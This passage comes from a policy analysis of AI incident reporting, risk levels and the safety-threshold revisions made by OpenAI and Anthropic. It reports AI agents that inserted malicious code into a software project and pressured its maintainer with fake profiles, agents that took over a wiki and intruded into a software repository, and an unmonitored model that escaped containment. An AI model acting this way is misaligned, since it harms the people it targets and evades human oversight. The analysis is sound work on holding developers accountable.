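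Aviation has dealt with this problem for 50 years. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Another airline's crew had made a similar mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and survived, but that airline's warning had not reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports.

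NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports, then sends warnings about hazards to the FAA and the industry. The FAA may not use the reports to punish anyone, except for accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported within ten days, provided the violation was not deliberate and certain other conditions hold. A separate agency investigates accidents and has the power to demand evidence. Congress bars its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, though courts can still hear the underlying facts.

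Keeping near-miss reports confidential lowers the fine needed to make reporting cheaper than hiding. Suppose reporting a near-miss costs a developer 5 in lawsuits and lost business, and there is a 10% chance that someone discovers it if the developer hides it. If the fine for hiding it is F, the expected cost of hiding is 0.1 × (5 + F), so reporting is cheaper only if F is above 45. If confidentiality reduces the cost of reporting to 1, a fine above 5 is enough. Raising the chance of discovery to 50%, without confidentiality, would also lower the threshold to 5.

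According to Hoefer, the research organisation GovAI recommends in a paper that incident-reporting regimes cover near-misses and encourage candid, early reports. Aviation's reporting arrangement would need changes to achieve this in AI. Removing the name from a report hides who submitted it when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so many readers could guess which one had submitted it. Giving immunity to a company that profits from speed is also different from giving it to a pilot who misread a chart.

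A reasonable compromise would bar anyone from using a near-miss report as evidence against the company that filed it, but still let victims sue over any harm and prove their case from other records. Companies that hid an incident would face a heavy fine. The body that receives the reports should have no power to punish. NIST fits that role fairly well, and federal guidance already recommends that developers send it voluntary reports. The Super Intelligence Force doesn't, since the FTC can take companies to court. Whatever the arrangement, incidents should never be kept secret from the people affected, who need to change their passwords or check their records straight away.

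### When the developer won't raise the alarm

The world learned of the Chernobyl explosion in April 1986 because a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later, before the Soviet Union had announced it. Several AI incidents in 2026 were also revealed by someone other than the developer. Hugging Face itself detected the intruder in its systems. On 4 August, according to a congressional letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 had targeted real people and organisations during a test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake online profiles to pressure its maintainer.

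OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and chose not to disclose it, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. After Reuters reported the episode in September, the company said the takeover wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software repository, only after others had made it public. OpenAI has since begun publishing regular reports on misbehaviour, starting with six cases. It deserves some credit for this, but it still chooses which cases to include, and it warned that the first six were not a full account.

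A developer should never be able to stop an alert by staying silent. Anyone whose system an AI agent has entered should be free to disclose the intrusion, whatever their contract with the developer. Employees need a protected way to report incidents to the authorities, which California's law partly provides. A national authority should be able to warn the public without the developer's consent. It should first give the developer perhaps 24 hours to correct factual errors, or less if people are in immediate danger.

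The cost-loss rule applies to these alerts too. A 5% chance that the threat is real may justify asking hospitals to check their logs for a specific address. Naming a company as the source should require much stronger evidence, because it could drive away its customers. The warning can go out before the source is named. Hugging Face's announcement on 16 July was useful to other companies several days before anyone could tell them whose agents were responsible.

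Outside evaluators are often the first to see a problem that the developer has missed or would prefer to keep quiet. Under the first of Anthropic's access tiers, they can't publish anything without the company's approval. Contracts with such terms should make an exception for alerts, so that an evaluator who finds an agent inside someone else's network can warn the network's owner the same day.

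## Revising levels and thresholds

A risk level can stay at 2 because the danger hasn't grown, or because someone raised the threshold for level 3 as the danger approached it. Suppose level 3 begins at a test score of 50 and a new model scores 60. If the developer has just raised the threshold to 70, the public still sees level 2 and may conclude that nothing has changed. The WHO invited suspicion that it had changed its threshold when it revised its description of a pandemic without notice in 2009, even though its official definition had stayed the same.

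Those who set risk levels must be able to change both the levels and the thresholds. A level should change when new facts warrant it under the existing rule, but changing a threshold alters the rule itself, so the two need different procedures.

### Raising quickly and lowering slowly

Suppose an office estimates each month the chance that an attack will cause a loss of 100 in the next month. Level 2 triggers a precaution that costs 2 a month and would prevent the loss, so the cost-loss rule sets the threshold at 2%. If the office uses that threshold both to raise and to lower the level, the level will flip back and forth as estimates move above and below 2%. The office could instead raise the level as soon as one estimate passes 2%, and lower it only after three monthly estimates in a row below 1%. The table applies both rules to a year of invented estimates.

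| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep | Oct | Nov | Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate (%) | 1.6 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Level, one threshold | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Level, separate conditions | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Using separate conditions instead of one threshold cuts the number of level changes from four to two, but Level 2 lasts nine months instead of two, partly because August's 1.1% restarts the count. The seven extra months of precautions cost 14 and avoid an expected loss of 7.9, for a net cost of 6.1. Since the slower rule avoids two changes, it is worth using if avoiding each one is worth more than about 3. That value includes the savings on new notices and retraining staff, and the trust people would lose if the level kept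 changing.

In this example, the level stays steady mostly because of the gap between the 2% and 1% thresholds. If the office had required only one month below 1%, the level would have come down in June and stayed down, at a net cost of 0.5. The three-month wait keeps the office from lowering the level because of a single estimate that is low by chance, and an office with very expensive precautions might reasonably choose a shorter wait.

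The wait before lowering a level should also suit the danger. British analysts lowered the terrorism level four days after raising it in May 2017, which can make sense when police have arrested the suspects. A model that can break into hospital computer systems will still be able to do so next month, so the wait should be longer. If the office discovers that it raised the level by mistake, for example because of a misplaced decimal point, it should correct the level at once and publish the error.

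AI developers don't have rules like this for their verbal ratings. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires a Risk Report every three to six months but sets no condition for lowering a rating. When Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August, outsiders could not know what would bring it back down.

### How AI companies have changed their thresholds

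The next table lists five changes that OpenAI and Anthropic made to their frameworks and one that OpenAI announced. Anthropic's 2026 wordings come from versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

| Change | Before | After | Stated reason | How near the models were |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's levels and categories, 15 April 2025 | Four levels; tracked risks included persuasion and "unknown unknowns" | Two levels, High and Critical; three tracked risks, without persuasion | A sharper focus on the risks that matter most | OpenAI had rated recent models Medium for persuasion, one level below the bar to release |
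| Anthropic's security standard, 14 May 2025 | Excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones | They add little to the dangers the standard addresses | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the standard eight days later |
| Anthropic's automated research, 2 April 2026 | A model could fit two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI, or AI could replace all the research staff | The old wording was ambiguous | Anthropic already found it hard to rule out an older, lower threshold |
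| Anthropic's novel weapons, 26 May 2026 | AI can "significantly help" attackers make weapons far worse than COVID-19 | AI can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, for weapons at least as bad as COVID-19 | To track the danger of concern better | Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant help |
| Anthropic's automated research, 8 July 2026 | Twice the pace expected without AI | Also twice the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much | AI might only be offsetting a slowdown | Anthropic's central estimate for 15 July was just below two |
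| OpenAI's rewrite, announced 18 August 2026 | The framework of April 2025 | Not yet written when announced | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | OpenAI confirmed Astra as Critical two weeks later |

**OpenAI's 2025 revision.** Part of the revision was sensible. OpenAI stopped distinguishing Low from Medium risk, which had made no difference to release because it could release models rated at either level. The company also began publishing reports on its safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

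The removal of persuasion is harder to defend. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers risks of severe harm, and in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* Zvi found only one technical ground for leaving persuasion out: the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepts that other teams can handle moderate persuasion risks, but argues that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become serious. He makes a similar complaint about "unknown unknowns". The old framework treated them as a category to prepare for, while under the new one OpenAI would revise the framework once it knew what they were.

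OpenAI has since returned to persuasion in a separate framework that explains how it meets legal requirements. That framework has risk tiers for "harmful manipulation" alongside cyber offence and loss of control, which suggests that the company can define levels for persuasion when someone else requires it.

**Anthropic's security standard.** Anthropic kept the threshold for its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards but reduced what they had to withstand, shortly before applying them to Claude Opus 4 as its policy provided. It argued that the main danger was large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause this than theft. Few employees could steal the model anyway. Anthropic (2026) describes the change as "a minor revision".

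Critics replied that nobody outside the company knew how many employees counted as sophisticated insiders, and that a company shouldn't weaken a security standard a week before it has to meet it. Anthropic's argument also holds only if a leak is much less likely than a jailbreak. One employee who steals a model and posts it online gives large numbers of people an unguarded copy, which can lead to the danger Anthropic described. Anthropic could have answered most of the criticism by stating whether its security already met the old standard.

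Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found another change at the same launch. In March 2025, Anthropic had dropped its 2023 promise to define its next safety level, ASL-4, before releasing a model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat groups, so it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That is a sensible design, but the change removed the only rule that forced the company to set the next threshold before it felt any pressure from that threshold.

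Anthropic has changed its threshold for automated research three times in 2026. The policy in force in early February set one threshold at the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic judged that its new model, Opus 4.6, had not reached it, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with the doubling of progress. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which was much of what the old policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold.

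In the April wording, Anthropic clarified that "two years of progress in one" meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, which is harder to achieve than twice the output per researcher. Anthropic said on its website that the substance had not changed significantly, but wrote in the policy's change log that there were "some substantive changes" to this threshold.

The July wording added a second comparison, with the earlier pace of progress. If a chip shortage would have halved the pace of AI progress, for example, but AI systems doing research brought it back to its old rate, progress would be twice as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic would then have crossed the April threshold but not the July one, because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic's reason is that progress in this case might continue at the same speed, while the threshold is meant to detect the start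 of runaway acceleration.

That is a fair account of the threshold's purpose, but adding a condition can only make a threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic also changed "could lead to even greater acceleration" to "seems likely to". In the example, AI would be responsible for half of all progress, and the company would have good reason to monitor its AI development closely whether or not the pace was rising. Reaching the same threshold also requires Anthropic to get outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report and to delay development if it has a clear lead, so raising the threshold postpones those duties too.

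The new wording probably didn't decide the verdict, though the timing gives reason for suspicion, since it took effect one week before the date for which Anthropic judged its models. People dispute whether the company had reached a factor of two, but its own central estimate was also below two on the April comparison. thezvi, who is often critical of Anthropic, found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable.

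The change made the novel weapons threshold stricter by counting a weapon as bad as COVID-19, where the old wording required something far worse. It also loosened the threshold, because significant help from the model is no longer enough. The model must now allow a well-funded team to do without one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from designing the weapon to spreading it.

The "significantly help" threshold was probably badly set. Almost any capable scientific assistant helps an expert team significantly, and a threshold that every new model crosses can't separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The new version also measures help against the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline won't rise as AI assistance becomes normal.

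Critics of the new threshold argue that if a model raises a team's chance of success from 2% to 10% without replacing its specialist, the danger has grown fivefold but the threshold may not register it. thezvi worries that Anthropic now considers only whether a model can substitute for experts. The Next Web reports that Anthropic itself says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but don't meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one, depending on whether the help extended to weapons far worse than COVID-19.

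OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules in response to the attack and to its finding that Astra might have reached a critical threshold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had reason to, since the old thresholds did not cover the weak containment behind the attack. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised stronger monitoring, alignment and containment throughout training.

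OpenAI began rewriting its rules just as a model reached the top level for the first time, which is a concern. It confirmed Astra as Critical under the existing framework, so it didn't use the rewrite to avoid the rating, but it could still change what the rating requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* suggests judging the new framework by whether it makes the emergency safeguards permanent.

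### Telling a correction from an evasion

Nobody can tell from the new wording alone why a company changed a threshold, because an honest engineer who found it badly drawn and a sales director who wanted it out of the way might propose the same sentence. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, points out that the company had always kept the right to revise its policy. thezvi agrees that some loosening has to be possible, since companies will never adopt strict rules that they can't relax. But he wants a much higher bar for loosening a threshold that a model is about to cross, and he expects companies to make real sacrifices to honour a rule they have come to think is wrong. Five tests would help outsiders judge a change.

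Advance notice of a revision lets critics find problems while the company can still fix them. OpenAI gave such notice in August 2026, when it announced its rewrite before finishing it. Anthropic promises only to publish a new version on or before the day it takes effect, so it could give no advance notice.

**Has the company judged its current models under both wordings?** This is the most informative of the tests, and it takes little extra work because the company has already gathered the evidence. Comparing the verdicts shows readers whether the change has made a difference yet and, if so, what that difference is. Anthropic could have written, for example, "Mythos 5 does not meet the new weapons threshold, and would (or would not) have met the old one."

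At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose threshold changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company. The trust can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers, but it cannot veto a threshold. Newman, Raman and colleagues argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (2025) that government, academia and civil society should help to set and oversee thresholds. An outside body might be slow, or leave a bad threshold in place because it doesn't understand the problem. Requiring its consent only for looser thresholds would limit these risks, because a company could still tighten a threshold immediately.

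**Is there a public change log?** Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that without change logs outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening. Anthropic's log is unusually good because it gives dates and reasons, and also records changes that add to the company's obligations, such as the duty to disclose every redaction in a public Risk Report. But the website's entry for March 2025 omitted the most important information. It mentioned the new promise to reconsider thresholds but not the old promise it replaced. Obsolete found the old promise discussed only in a marked-up copy of the policy. METR's practice was better when it updated its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report. It kept the original online, recommended that readers use it, and listed the differences in an appendix.

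California's SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its safety framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state can also fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, which gives the company a reason to loosen a promise before breaking it. Anthropic uses separate documents to comply with such laws, so SB 53 may not cover changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy.

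**Does a looser threshold take effect only after a delay?** None of the changes in the table seems to have had a delay. With a three-month delay, Anthropic would have released Claude Opus 4 under the old security standard, or announced that it did not meet that standard. Its August 2026 Risk Report would have used the April wording for automated research and the older wording for novel weapons.

A rule that delays looser thresholds has to handle changes that are hard to classify. Anthropic could have called its change to the weapons threshold a tightening, because less destructive weapons now count, while critics could have called it a loosening. A developer can avoid this argument by applying both the old and new wordings during the delay and treating a model as over the threshold if it crosses either one. Anything stricter then takes effect immediately and anything looser has to wait, without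 anyone having to classify the change.

A company will sometimes fail these tests and still be right about the threshold. It will then have to persuade people who cannot check whether it is right.

### Scoring past levels

Level-setters should also go back and compare their levels with what happened. The usual tool is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each prediction, take the probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it didn't, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are five invented predictions from an AI risk office, each for the following six months:

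| Prediction | Probability | Happened? | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user publishes a way around the safeguards | 90% | Yes | 0.01 |
| The next model crosses the early-warning threshold | 80% | Yes | 0.04 |
| An agent gets out of its test environment | 60% | No | 0.36 |
| Testers find a gap in the monitoring | 30% | No | 0.09 |
| Criminals use the model against a hospital | 10% | No | 0.01 |

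The squares add up to 0.51, so the score is about 0.10. Someone who gave every event a 40% chance, the share that came true, would have scored 0.24. The office did better than that, though five predictions are far too few to establish skill. A rating such as "low" can be scored this way only if the level-setter has attached a probability to it.

Brier scores barely distinguish accurate from inaccurate estimates of the rarest harms. Suppose the true yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, and one office gives that figure while another gives 1 in 100,000. If the true chance is p and an office states q, its average score over many years is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The first term is the same for both offices. The second is zero for the correct office and only about 0.000001 for the other, even though its estimate is wrong by a factor of 100.

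Waiting doesn't help much to show which office is right either. The chance of 20 years without a catastrophe is 98% if the first office is right and 99.98% if the second is, so 20 quiet years would barely favour the second. Even at the first office's higher rate, it would take nearly 700 years to have an even chance of seeing a catastrophe.

An office can score its predictions about smaller, more frequent events that could lead to a catastrophe, like those in the table. If it keeps underestimating how often attackers get past the safeguards, its estimate for catastrophic misuse is probably too low as well. This inference is only as good as the theory connecting the small events to the large one, and a disaster that happens another way won't show up in the record beforehand. Someone outside the office should choose some of the questions, because otherwise the office could score well by predicting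 things that everybody expects.

An office can also check its past levels against later discoveries. When Anthropic corrected its February rating for known weapons, it wrote that the gap it had found in its filters made "other, similar issues unknown to us" more likely. The office could count such corrections over several years. If its errors are random, past levels should turn out too low about as often as too high, and a long run of corrections in one direction would be evidence of bias.

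All of this depends on keeping the old thresholds. A "low" from February and a "low" from August can't go into the same record if the definition changed in between. Whenever a level-setter changes a definition, it should recalculate its earlier levels under the new one and publish them beside the originals.
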